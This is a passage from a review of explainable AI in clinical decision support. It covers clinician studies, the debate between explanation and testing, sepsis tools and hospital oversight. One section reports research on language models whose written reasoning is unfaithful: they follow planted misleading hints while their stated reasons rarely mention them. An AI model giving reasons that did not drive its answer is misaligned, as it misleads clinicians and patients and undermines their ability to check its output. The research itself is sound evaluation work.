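Attributions scored highest on every measure, but still below 1, which meant "agree somewhat". When participants rated each type of explanation as a whole at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Almost half wanted more than one type together, and 77% wanted an attribution to show only the few most important inputs. Physicians valued explanations more after using them, but nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do.

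Both the model and the expert who checked the cases rated every patient in this study as high risk. The participants therefore saw no false alarms, and the study cannot show whether their extra trust was justified. Participants also reported their own understanding. A nurse who says she understands an attribution may still think that treating the top item would lower the patient's risk.

The COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues did include wrong predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine, each reviewed ten real cases. They saw an opaque model's prediction of "hospital" or "home" for each patient, with a SHAP chart and a small decision tree to explain it. They also saw the prediction of a Bayesian network, a readable model that represents how its variables depend on one another.

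SHAP was the favourite overall. Infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their ratings. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One of them said the tree resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. The readable network scored lowest for both clarity and usefulness, so people do not necessarily find a model easy to use just because they can inspect it. In two recorded sessions, clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

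The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions on average, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. This does not prove that the explanations misled them, because nobody recorded their opinions before they saw the explanations. The cases with correct predictions also came first, which may have built trust. "Wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not necessarily the best decision for a borderline patient.

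Neither study supports choosing an explanation method by popularity alone. Clinicians may prefer SHAP because a short bar chart is quick to read, but that does not make the prediction right or mean that the chart accurately reflects how the model reached it. Experiments that compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations are needed to test whether explanations improve them.

### Language models that state their own reasons

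A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, often as a chain of thought, which is a series of steps written before the answer. AICare uses a language model to write its summaries, but a separate model calculates the risk, so the summary restates that model's numbers. When a language model gives the advice itself, its written steps may seem to need no further explanation because they look like the reasoning that produced the answer.

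In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the explanations language models give for their answers are often not faithful. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the output and correctly describes how those factors led to it. A faithful explanation may leave out minor calculations, but the steps it states must affect the answer, and it must not omit anything important that the answer depends on. In one example they cite, researchers traced how a language model added 36 and 59 and found that it had partly relied on memorised patterns for adding numbers of roughly that size. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

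Barez and colleagues also examined how researchers use chains of thought. Of 35 papers on medical AI, 14 relied on the written steps as a true account of the model's reasoning, for instance to diagnose its errors. The main claims of those 14 papers would fail if the steps were unfaithful. The sample is small, and a language model did most of the sorting, with some manual checks.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so reading the steps more carefully cannot show whether it did. To find out, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Several groups have done this with questions from medical licensing exams.

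*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared how strongly each fact in a question affected a model's answer with how often its explanations gave that fact as a reason. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, with an uncertainty range of 0.18 to 0.77, and the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival had one of the largest effects on a model's answer, but the model's explanations rarely mentioned it.

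*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. Each model answered and quoted the part of the question supporting each step of its reasoning. When the researchers blanked out one quoted part at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reported a similar test of six mostly smaller models on 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23% of the time.

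These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. A good doctor who suspects pneumonia because a patient has a fever, a cough and crackles in the lungs will still suspect it if someone deletes the cough from the notes. Similarly, removing one clue at a time shows whether the model needed each clue, not whether it used it. Afolabi and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound on how much the stated steps mattered.

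The same problem affects a more surprising result. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 40% of incorrect answers but only 21% of correct ones, and they suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. The difference could also arise because easy questions, which models more often get right, tend to contain several clues pointing to the same answer, so removing one matters less. Some models also changed their answers when asked an identical question again, so part of the effect may come from unstable answers.

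The evidence from misleading hints is harder to dismiss. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. An explicit hint is a crude test, since developers train these models to follow what users tell them. But a referral letter that confidently states a wrong diagnosis could plausibly have a similar effect, and the doctor reading the model's explanation might see only medical reasons for agreeing with the letter.

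The three newer models barely responded to irrelevant patterns in the order of the answer options, which had influenced earlier models. Training a model to reason at length also seems to make it more likely to mention the hints that influenced it. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, mentioned such hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. In another test they cite, R1's rate was only 39%, so these rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. They acknowledge an objection that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

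Patients may be less able than doctors to judge such answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 real health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople gave all three models similar ratings. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand. The groups were small, but the result is a reason for doctors to explain a model's advice in their own words rather than hand patients its text.

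A clinician can still treat stated reasons as claims to check. If the stated reason for avoiding a drug that raises potassium is that the patient's potassium is 6.2, she can look up the result and judge the argument as she would a colleague's. Barez and colleagues also support using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as anyone who presents them as explanations tests whether they are faithful. But a clinician can check only what the text mentions. In the hint experiment, a doctor reading ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasons would have had to spot the medical error herself, because the text almost never revealed what had caused it.

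## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

A hospital can count how often a tool's predictions come true even if it cannot tell whether an explanation of them is faithful. Some philosophers and researchers think this count matters most, and that clinicians may use a tool nobody understands if careful testing shows that it works.

### The comparison with drugs

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known argument for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. They use both because the drugs help patients. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes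 up for the lost accuracy.

Suppose a hospital where 300 patients a year develop sepsis is choosing between two tools with the same number of false alarms. If the opaque tool catches 80% of cases and the readable one catches 75%, choosing the readable tool means missing 15 more patients a year. London would ask what benefit the readable tool gives patients in return for those missed cases.

He adds that plausible theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed the theory was wrong. A doctor who accepts a prediction because its explanation sounds sensible could make a similar mistake.

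London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia case. He would limit each tool to the decisions for which it has passed a test, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Like Caruana, he thinks the pneumonia model was unsuitable only for deciding whom to send home, a task nobody had tested it for.

That rule would have kept the pneumonia model out of admission decisions, but it does not show how a hospital could safely test a model for that purpose. A trial that used the model to decide who went home would have exposed the asthma problem only by putting asthmatic patients at risk. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. They think London's side is wrong to present thorough testing and a model that people can inspect as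 alternatives, since a hospital can demand both.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more general form, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a tool's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results, even if she cannot follow the calculation.

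Their example is "dose-AI", an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence could show that it is reliable. Developers can check its answers against known solutions and measured data. They can test whether its results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. They can look at whether similar programs have succeeded or failed. Experts can also judge whether its results make medical sense.

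Durán and Jongsma also object to added explanations. If a second program explains dose-AI, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque. The objection is weaker for a readable model, because the doctor can inspect the calculation directly. Durán and Jongsma do accept that information about a model's inner workings can add to the evidence that it is reliable.

One difficulty is that a process can be reliable in general but unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose dose-AI gives the right dose to 940 of 950 patients with healthy kidneys but to only 25 of 50 with severe kidney disease. It is right for 96.5% of all patients, but a doctor treating someone with severe kidney disease should expect it to be right only half the time. To use the evidence properly, she has to know which patients the testers included and whether they reported results for patients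 like hers.

Durán and Jongsma think that doctors must still decide what to do when a tool's result is reliable. In their example, a tool detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, because the infection can kill. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups can trust the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. Choosing between the two approaches requires judging which harm is worse, and testing the tool's accuracy cannot settle that question.

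### Whether explanations help with one patient

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), offers a third argument for testing. As Cinà and colleagues summarize it, explanation methods can be useful for studying a model in general but not for deciding whether to trust its output for one patient. Users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

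The problem is clearest in medical imaging, where a saliency map marks an area without showing what the model detected there. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a 2022 study in which these maps consistently did worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on X-rays, though newer methods may do better.

Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mostly to images. In a health record, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that a prediction is based on body weight and blood glucose can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. This can catch some errors, such as a mistyped weight, but it helps less when the inputs are correct and the model has weighed them badly, because a doctor has no independent way of knowing how many percentage points a glucose result should change the predicted risk.

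### The reply: accurate tools do not necessarily help patients

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque tools could bring large benefits, but they think London is too quick to infer that accurate tools will improve patients' health. A prediction helps a patient only if somebody reads it, believes it and does something useful. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would give better results overall. This tendency is more common among experts and among people who find the program opaque.

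A hypothetical example shows how this could reverse London's calculation. An opaque tool flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors act on half of the alerts, so 40 patients benefit. A readable tool flags only 75, but doctors act on 60% of the alerts, so 45 patients benefit.

Some clinicians also care less about accuracy than London assumes. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some users of a tool for examining tissue samples wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, and a rough guide was good enough because they would then examine those areas themselves.

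The argument shows that a less accurate tool could do more good, but not how often this happens. Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which patients did better with a readable tool than with a more accurate opaque one. Training might also be a better way to reduce doctors' aversion than giving up accuracy. And patients may not share the doctors' preference. In a study of citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to put explanation ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields.

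The two sides are closer than their language suggests, because both treat the effect on patients as the deciding test. London objects to preferring simple models without evidence that patients benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues raise the same objection to preferring accurate ones.

### Where the drug comparison holds

Drug trials are a good standard of proof for AI risk tools. Researchers can randomly assign wards or patients to use a tool or go without it, and count deaths in each group, even if they don't understand how the tool works. Drug labels are also a useful model for describing software, because they state what a drug is for, who should not take it and which harms to expect.

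This view is less convincing when a hospital wants to rely on results from elsewhere. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that a model's accuracy carries over to new places less well than a drug effect established in randomised trials. A hospital may treat different patients, use different cameras or record diagnoses differently. He cites models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but often relied on text printed on the film, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model could fail in a hospital that positions its patients differently.

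Drug trials have weaknesses too. Cinà and colleagues note that they often enrol unrepresentative patients and can become outdated, so the difference is partly one of degree. But aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, whereas two hospitals may use a risk tool under the same name with different alert thresholds and, because each refitted it to local patients, different weights. A supplier can also change the software after the trial.

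A drug acts on the body once the patient has swallowed it, but a risk tool affects patients only through what staff do in response. A trial therefore tests the tool together with the alert system, the staffing and the treatment that follows. A hospital with half as many nurses on duty at night may not get the same result from identical software. Few of the tools in use have been tested in a randomised trial, so most hospitals have to rely on studies of how well a tool predicts.

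### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model was available to hundreds of American hospitals before outsiders had tested it. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63.

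With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all hospital stays. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of those patients. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and a delay in receiving antibiotics, and these were the patients the alert was most likely to help.

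This episode supports the case for testing, because the researchers found the weakness by comparing scores with what happened to patients, without access to the formula. But such a test can come late, as this one did when many hospitals were already using the model. Someone who had seen the list of inputs might have questioned the model earlier, because the list included antibiotic orders.

The second version later did better than the first at Michigan and three other health systems. But the evaluations described earlier measured only how well it predicts sepsis, not whether its alerts save lives.

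### Two trials with different results

A trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis shows that good predictions may not improve patients' outcomes. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients Hospitalized on General Medical Wards* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested an algorithm that picked out sicker patients. Of the 2,353 patients who reached its alert threshold, 10.4% died in hospital, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 who did not. Nurses received the alerts on only some wards, and patients who reached the threshold on those wards were as likely to die or move to intensive care as those who reached it on the other wards.

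The trial cannot show which step failed. Staff may have already known these patients were very ill, or may have had no better treatment to offer. Either way, a hospital that looked only at the algorithm's accuracy would have expected a benefit that patients did not get.

A larger trial, of an early warning system called CONCERN, had a better result. The system looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra checks of vital signs, which nurses may do when a patient worries them. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use CONCERN or give usual care for a year, covering 60,893 hospital stays. At any given time, patients on units with the system had about a 36% lower risk of dying in hospital (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Their stays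 were also shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, which could mean that staff recognised deterioration sooner, though the trial does not prove that.

Like the first Epic model, CONCERN partly detects what staff already suspect. This looked like a flaw in the Epic model, because an alert that repeats a doctor's own suspicion adds nothing, but it may be useful in CONCERN, because a nurse's worry can reach a doctor who has not seen the patient for hours. To judge an input, people need to know who will receive the result and what that person already knows.

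### What clinicians ask to know

Supporters of testing want clinicians to know what a tool is for, which patients it suits, what outcome it predicts, how well calibrated it is, how often it errs at the chosen threshold, where it is known to fail and when it was last tested. Interviews suggest that clinicians want much of this too, but the documents they receive do not always include it.

Mingels (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024 for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Participants wanted above all to compare the current patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model built on patients with one stage of cancer spread would suit a patient with the next stage. Clinicians also wanted to know which patients the developers had left out, such as pregnant women.

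Participants found the AUROC hard to use. One explained that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 is still no good if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question. Several preferred counts of false positives and false negatives, and clinicians wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on.

There was less agreement about warnings. AI experts suggested that the software should refuse to give a prediction for patients outside its tested range, or at least show a pop-up. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, because a fit 72-year-old may have more in common with younger patients than with others of the same age. They also expected colleagues to click past pop-ups and forget disclaimers. Mingels illustrates the risk with INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning after curative treatment. Researchers used it to guide the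 choice of the initial treatment, and the recommendations were inadequate.

Participants also reviewed three existing formats. Their favourite was the first page of Model Facts, a short summary for clinicians modelled on the boxes that explain a drug's benefits and harms to patients. But it left out the size of the training data and the exclusion criteria, which they found in TRIPOD-AI, a longer checklist for research papers. Model Cards, which software developers write mainly for one another, were the least popular. Most participants wanted a short summary inside the software that they could click for details.

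This was a small convenience sample of eight clinicians, all from specialised or academic centres. Mingels knew some of them beforehand, and they all saw the formats in the same order. Clinicians also do not always need what they ask for. Some treated the size of the training data as a sign of quality, but even a very large dataset can contain the asthma pattern.

In a second analysis of the same interviews, published in November, Mingels and Penders (2026) found that no single list of facts suits everyone, because needs vary with a clinician's role and the situation. Clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use a result and what to do next, while AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance measures. Clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support when a tool was uncertain or wrong.

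The earlier study *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2019) gives explanations a larger role. Clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine wanted to see which inputs had driven a prediction, partly so they could justify their decisions to colleagues. The findings may differ from those of the Dutch study mostly because Tonekaboni and colleagues asked about explanations, while Mingels asked about information and showed people summary sheets. Clinicians in both studies wanted to know where a model might fail.

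Clinicians in the 2019 study also said they would keep using a tool if it repeatedly proved right about their own patients. That is understandable, but personal experience is a weak test. If one alert in five is correct, a doctor has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that her next five alerts will all be false. She might abandon a useful tool after a bad week, or trust a poor one after a good week. With a summary of thousands of cases, she is less likely to make either mistake.

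### A one-page label

The following label is for an invented tool at an invented hospital. It covers the facts that supporters of testing ask for. US rules have required suppliers of certified record software to make many of these facts available.

| Ward Sepsis Alert 3.1 | Northfield Hospital |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prompts staff to examine a patient for sepsis. Does not diagnose sepsis or recommend treatment. |
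| Use for | Adults on general medical and surgical wards. |
| Do not use for | Children, pregnant patients, intensive care, or patients already receiving treatment for sepsis. |
| Outcome predicted | Infection with new organ failure before the patient leaves the ward. Updated every hour. |
| Training data | 210,000 ward stays at six other hospitals, 2019–2023. |
| Local test | 12,000 ward stays here, January–June 2026. |
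| Alert threshold | Predicted risk of 12% or more. |
| Results per 1,000 stays | 30 patients develop sepsis. 20 have an alert first and 10 do not. Another 80 have an alert but never develop sepsis. |
| Calibration on arrival | Of patients given a 5% risk, 5% developed sepsis. Of those given 15%, 14% did. Of those given 40%, only 25% did. |
| Known failures | Misses more patients who take steroids, which can hide a fever. Unreliable before the first blood count. Many false alerts on the day after major surgery. |
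| Effect on patients | Unknown. No trial has tested whether the alerts reduce deaths. |
| Last test | September 2026. Next due March 2027, or after any software update. |
| More information | Results by patient group, full test report, and a contact for reporting errors. |

A nurse can work out from the label that one alert in five is right (20 of 100). The average chance of sepsis for patients without an alert is about 1% (10 of 900). A feverish, confused patient who takes steroids is at much higher risk, and according to the label, the tool often misses such patients. A doctor who sees a predicted risk of 40% when a patient arrives knows that the true risk is closer to 25%.

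The size of the local test also matters. Northfield's 12,000 stays included 360 patients with sepsis, and the tool caught 240 of them, a sensitivity of about 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 71%. A small hospital with 30 cases might find the same 67%, but its interval would run from about 49% to 81%, too wide to show whether the tool works as well there as elsewhere. The hospital would have to collect cases for longer or pool its results with similar hospitals.

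A good label will not help if nobody opens it, and the Dutch clinicians doubted that busy colleagues would read much. Northfield could put the two most useful facts on the alert itself: that about one in five such alerts is right and, where it applies, that the tool has not been tested on patients like this one.

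## The view that hospitals, not only clinicians, must do the overseeing

An AI risk tool can pass its tests, carry an accurate label and still go wrong a year later. Some researchers think individual clinicians, however well informed, see too few patients to notice.

Normally, 20% of the Northfield tool's alerts are correct. If a change in how the laboratory reports results lowered that to 12%, a doctor who answers 25 alerts in three months would expect three correct ones instead of five. But even with the tool working normally, she has about a 23% chance of seeing three or fewer, so she has no good reason to suspect a fault. The whole hospital would have about 600 alerts in the same three months, and its correct alerts would fall from about 120 to 72, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

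She learns even less about the patients the tool misses. No alert appears for them, and by the time their sepsis is obvious, another team may be treating them. To count these patients, someone has to review the records of everyone who had no alert.

### Green's argument

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a broader case against relying on individuals. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world about people overseeing government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

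Green finds that most research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. They show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Green attributes the problem to agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to pick out its mistakes.

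A second flaw follows from this. If officials believe a person will catch the errors, they may approve a tool they would not trust on its own. When it fails, they can blame the person who used it. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched the wrong man. The suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. A hospital would do something similar if it bought a sepsis tool that misses two-thirds of cases and added a line telling doctors to use their clinical judgement.

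Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and to include evidence that staff can oversee it as proposed. The agency could then use the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the justification.

Green's main examples come from courts, police forces and welfare offices. A doctor who doubts a prediction can repeat a blood test or examine the patient again in an hour, but a judge has no comparable way to check a prediction about re-arrest. Human oversight may therefore work somewhat better in hospitals, at least for the outputs that doctors stop to question. Green also accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says it is an open question by how much.

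Both of his stages come before launch, but a hospital also needs checks afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because patients, treatments, equipment and coding systems change.

### What a hospital does before launch

Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke Health built for its own hospitals in North Carolina, shows what such oversight involves. The tool's makers, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, give the fullest account in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020). *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) reports that Duke Health paid for the tool's development and validation, and that foundations supported an outside study of how staff used it.

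A hospital's first step is to decide what the tool is for. Duke's clinicians proposed the project in 2015, after an earlier alert had worn staff out without improving outcomes. The team first examined the hospital's records and found that 68% of sepsis cases appeared within 24 hours of arrival in the emergency department, so it started there. It also found that doctors often gave only part of the recommended treatment. Among 1,377 adults who developed sepsis in the department between March and August 2018, 90% had blood cultures within the three-hour limit, 77% had a lactate test and 62% had antibiotics. Only 51% had all three. The team therefore designed software to track treatment as well as predict sepsis. These figures also gave Duke a baseline, which a hospital needs to tell whether a tool has improved anything.

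Duke chose an opaque model, a neural network that processes a patient's measurements as a sequence over time. Clinical leaders gave up interpretability for a higher positive predictive value, reasoning that sepsis has many causes and the treatment is largely the same for all of them. By contrast, the Agency for Clinical Innovation in New South Wales, Australia, recommends explainable models over black boxes in *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*.

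Next, the hospital tests the tool on its own past patients, using the measures on the Northfield label. Duke had trained its model on local records, but a hospital that buys a tool has to run this test separately. Past records can make a tool look better than it is. For example, they may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although the doctor saw it an hour later. In the test, the tool then appears to give an hour more warning than it would on the ward.

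Silent running deals with this problem. The software calculates scores from live data, but the staff treating the patients do not see them. The hospital can compare live scores with archived ones, count the alerts that staff would have received, and check how many were right. Duke ran Sepsis Watch silently for three months and corrected differences in how the live data were formatted. Clinical leaders also reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, when they could see what had happened to each patient. They had instructions to contact the treating team if a patient needed immediate help. A silent period is also the hospital's last chance to measure the tool's performance before staff act on its alerts and their treatment changes the outcomes.

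The hospital should set the alert threshold with the people who will answer the alerts. At Duke these were the nurses of the rapid response team, who already went to deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day during the silent period, about seven patients were at high risk, and another list showed about 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis. A hospital should report both the number of alerts per nurse and the number of patients the threshold misses.

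Duke trained the nurses in person, using a copy of the software filled with invented patients. Organisers also spent nearly a dozen hours a week during the final month building working relationships between the nurses and emergency doctors, because the two groups had previously had little contact. Attendance is easy to record but is a poor measure of training. A better test would include some patients the tool gets wrong and count how many of those errors the trainees catch.

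### What it does afterwards

Sepsis Watch went live on 5 November 2018. On each 12-hour shift, one nurse carried a tablet showing every adult in the emergency department, on top of her other duties. She called the emergency doctor about each patient who had sepsis or was at high risk of it. The patient went onto the treatment list only if the senior doctor agreed.

A committee of nurses, doctors and administrators received weekly reports and approved changes. It tracked the number of new patients per day, how long each waited before a nurse moved them to another list, and how many on the treatment list received each part of the treatment on time. In one early change, prompted by staff feedback, the nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly instead of passing reminders through a charge nurse. The team also removed a "snooze" function that had hidden patients for 12 hours.

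These reports show whether patients received treatment, but not whether doctors were right to dismiss the others. To judge that, a hospital needs a log of each output, the clinician's response and reason, and what happened to the patient.

The override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject, is the most obvious figure to take from the log, but it is hard to interpret alone. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations from a dosing tool, of which 50 are wrong.

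| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses rejected | 45 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Correct doses rejected | 5 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |

Doctors on Ward A are checking well, while those on Ward B are doing no better than if they rejected doses at random. A rejection rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the tool is almost never wrong or that everyone is clicking "accept" without looking. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which would penalise a ward for having a good tool.

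The hospital can separate these cases by having a pharmacist review a random sample of the doses that doctors accepted. In a sample of 200, she would expect to find about one wrong dose on Ward A and ten on Ward B. The hospital can also estimate in advance how often clinicians should override a tool. If only one sepsis alert in five is right, careful clinicians should dismiss about 80% of them, so a low dismissal rate would suggest that patients are getting unnecessary antibiotics.

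Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for each override. The reasons are useful because if ten doctors give the same reason, the tool may have a fault. But if rejecting a dose takes five minutes and accepting it takes one click, tired doctors will accept more wrong doses.

### Watching for drift

An AI risk tool can become less accurate if the patients, the data or the link between the data and the outcome changes over time. Hospitals can look for this change, called drift, in the inputs or in the results.

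Duke built a page showing daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs. If a laboratory switched the units it uses to report lactate, the average would jump from about 2 to about 18, and somebody looking at the page could find the fault the next morning. Averages are less useful when the inputs look normal but mean something different, for instance when doctors have begun ordering a test for healthier patients.

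To catch that, the hospital has to recheck the tool's calibration. If a month's predicted risks add up to 60 cases but 90 patients develop sepsis, the tool is underestimating risk. This check is slower, because staff must wait for outcomes and confirm the diagnoses. The hospital also has to repeat it for different groups of patients.

When a tool helps clinicians prevent the outcome it predicts, its accuracy can seem to have drifted. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted sepsis risk of 20%, and early treatment prompted by the alerts prevents sepsis in eight of the 20 who would have developed it. The hospital then records 12 cases, and the tool seems to overestimate risk. If a data scientist refits it to these records, it will give lower risks to the patients whom the alerts are helping. This resembles the asthma problem in the pneumonia records, except that here the tool itself has created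 the misleading pattern. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say researchers are still working on it.

Staff also need a quick way to report a suspected error, and someone has to investigate and tell them what happened. The tablet at Duke included a two-minute feedback form. During the six-month pilot, the system was available 99.34% of the time, which implies about 29 hours of interruptions. In one incident, the software kept running but the data stopped updating. This is more dangerous than a blank screen because a nurse could mistake an old score for a current one.

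One named person should be able to switch the tool off at any hour, without waiting for a committee. The hospital can set triggers for a shutdown in advance, such as two months in which fewer than one alert in ten is correct, and rehearse one to see how long it takes. Staff also need to know how they will look for sepsis without the tool. Sendak and colleagues describe how the committee approved changes to Sepsis Watch, but not who could withdraw it.

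### What Sepsis Watch cost and achieved

Duke estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped. Much of this time went into building the model and the software, so a hospital that buys a finished tool would need less. But the total does not include the nurses' time on every shift afterwards.

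In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, a Duke manager reported that the share of patients who received the complete sepsis treatment rose from 28% before the tool launched to 63% in the months after. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* claims that the share treated fully within three hours doubled.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. The 28% baseline is an average going back to 2016, while Sendak and colleagues give 51% for the six months from March 2018. The two figures may use different definitions, or treatment may have been improving before the launch. If 51% is the fairer baseline, the gain is about 12 percentage points rather than 35.

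The evidence that the programme reduced deaths is weaker. HIMSS, a health technology organisation, says that it cut sepsis mortality by 31%, but the claim appears on a page promoting HIMSS's own hospital-rating scheme, which doesn't give the number of deaths or the periods compared. The trial registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists 32,003 patients in a single group and shows no results. Duke considered randomising patients but feared that the specially trained nurses would treat both groups alike, and chose a before-and-after comparison instead. That design cannot separate the software's effect from that of the training, phone calls and extra attention to sepsis that came with it.

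There is better evidence that the model itself works elsewhere. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.18 to 0.25. So the model ranked patients very well, but most of its alerts would still be false at many thresholds. Several of the researchers had helped build the tool.

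### How often hospitals keep watching

Few hospitals have published an account as detailed as Duke's. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, which Nong and colleagues analysed in Health Affairs, 61% of hospitals with predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% said they had tested for bias. Practice may well have improved since. A hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch, so the figures do not show how many keep checking.

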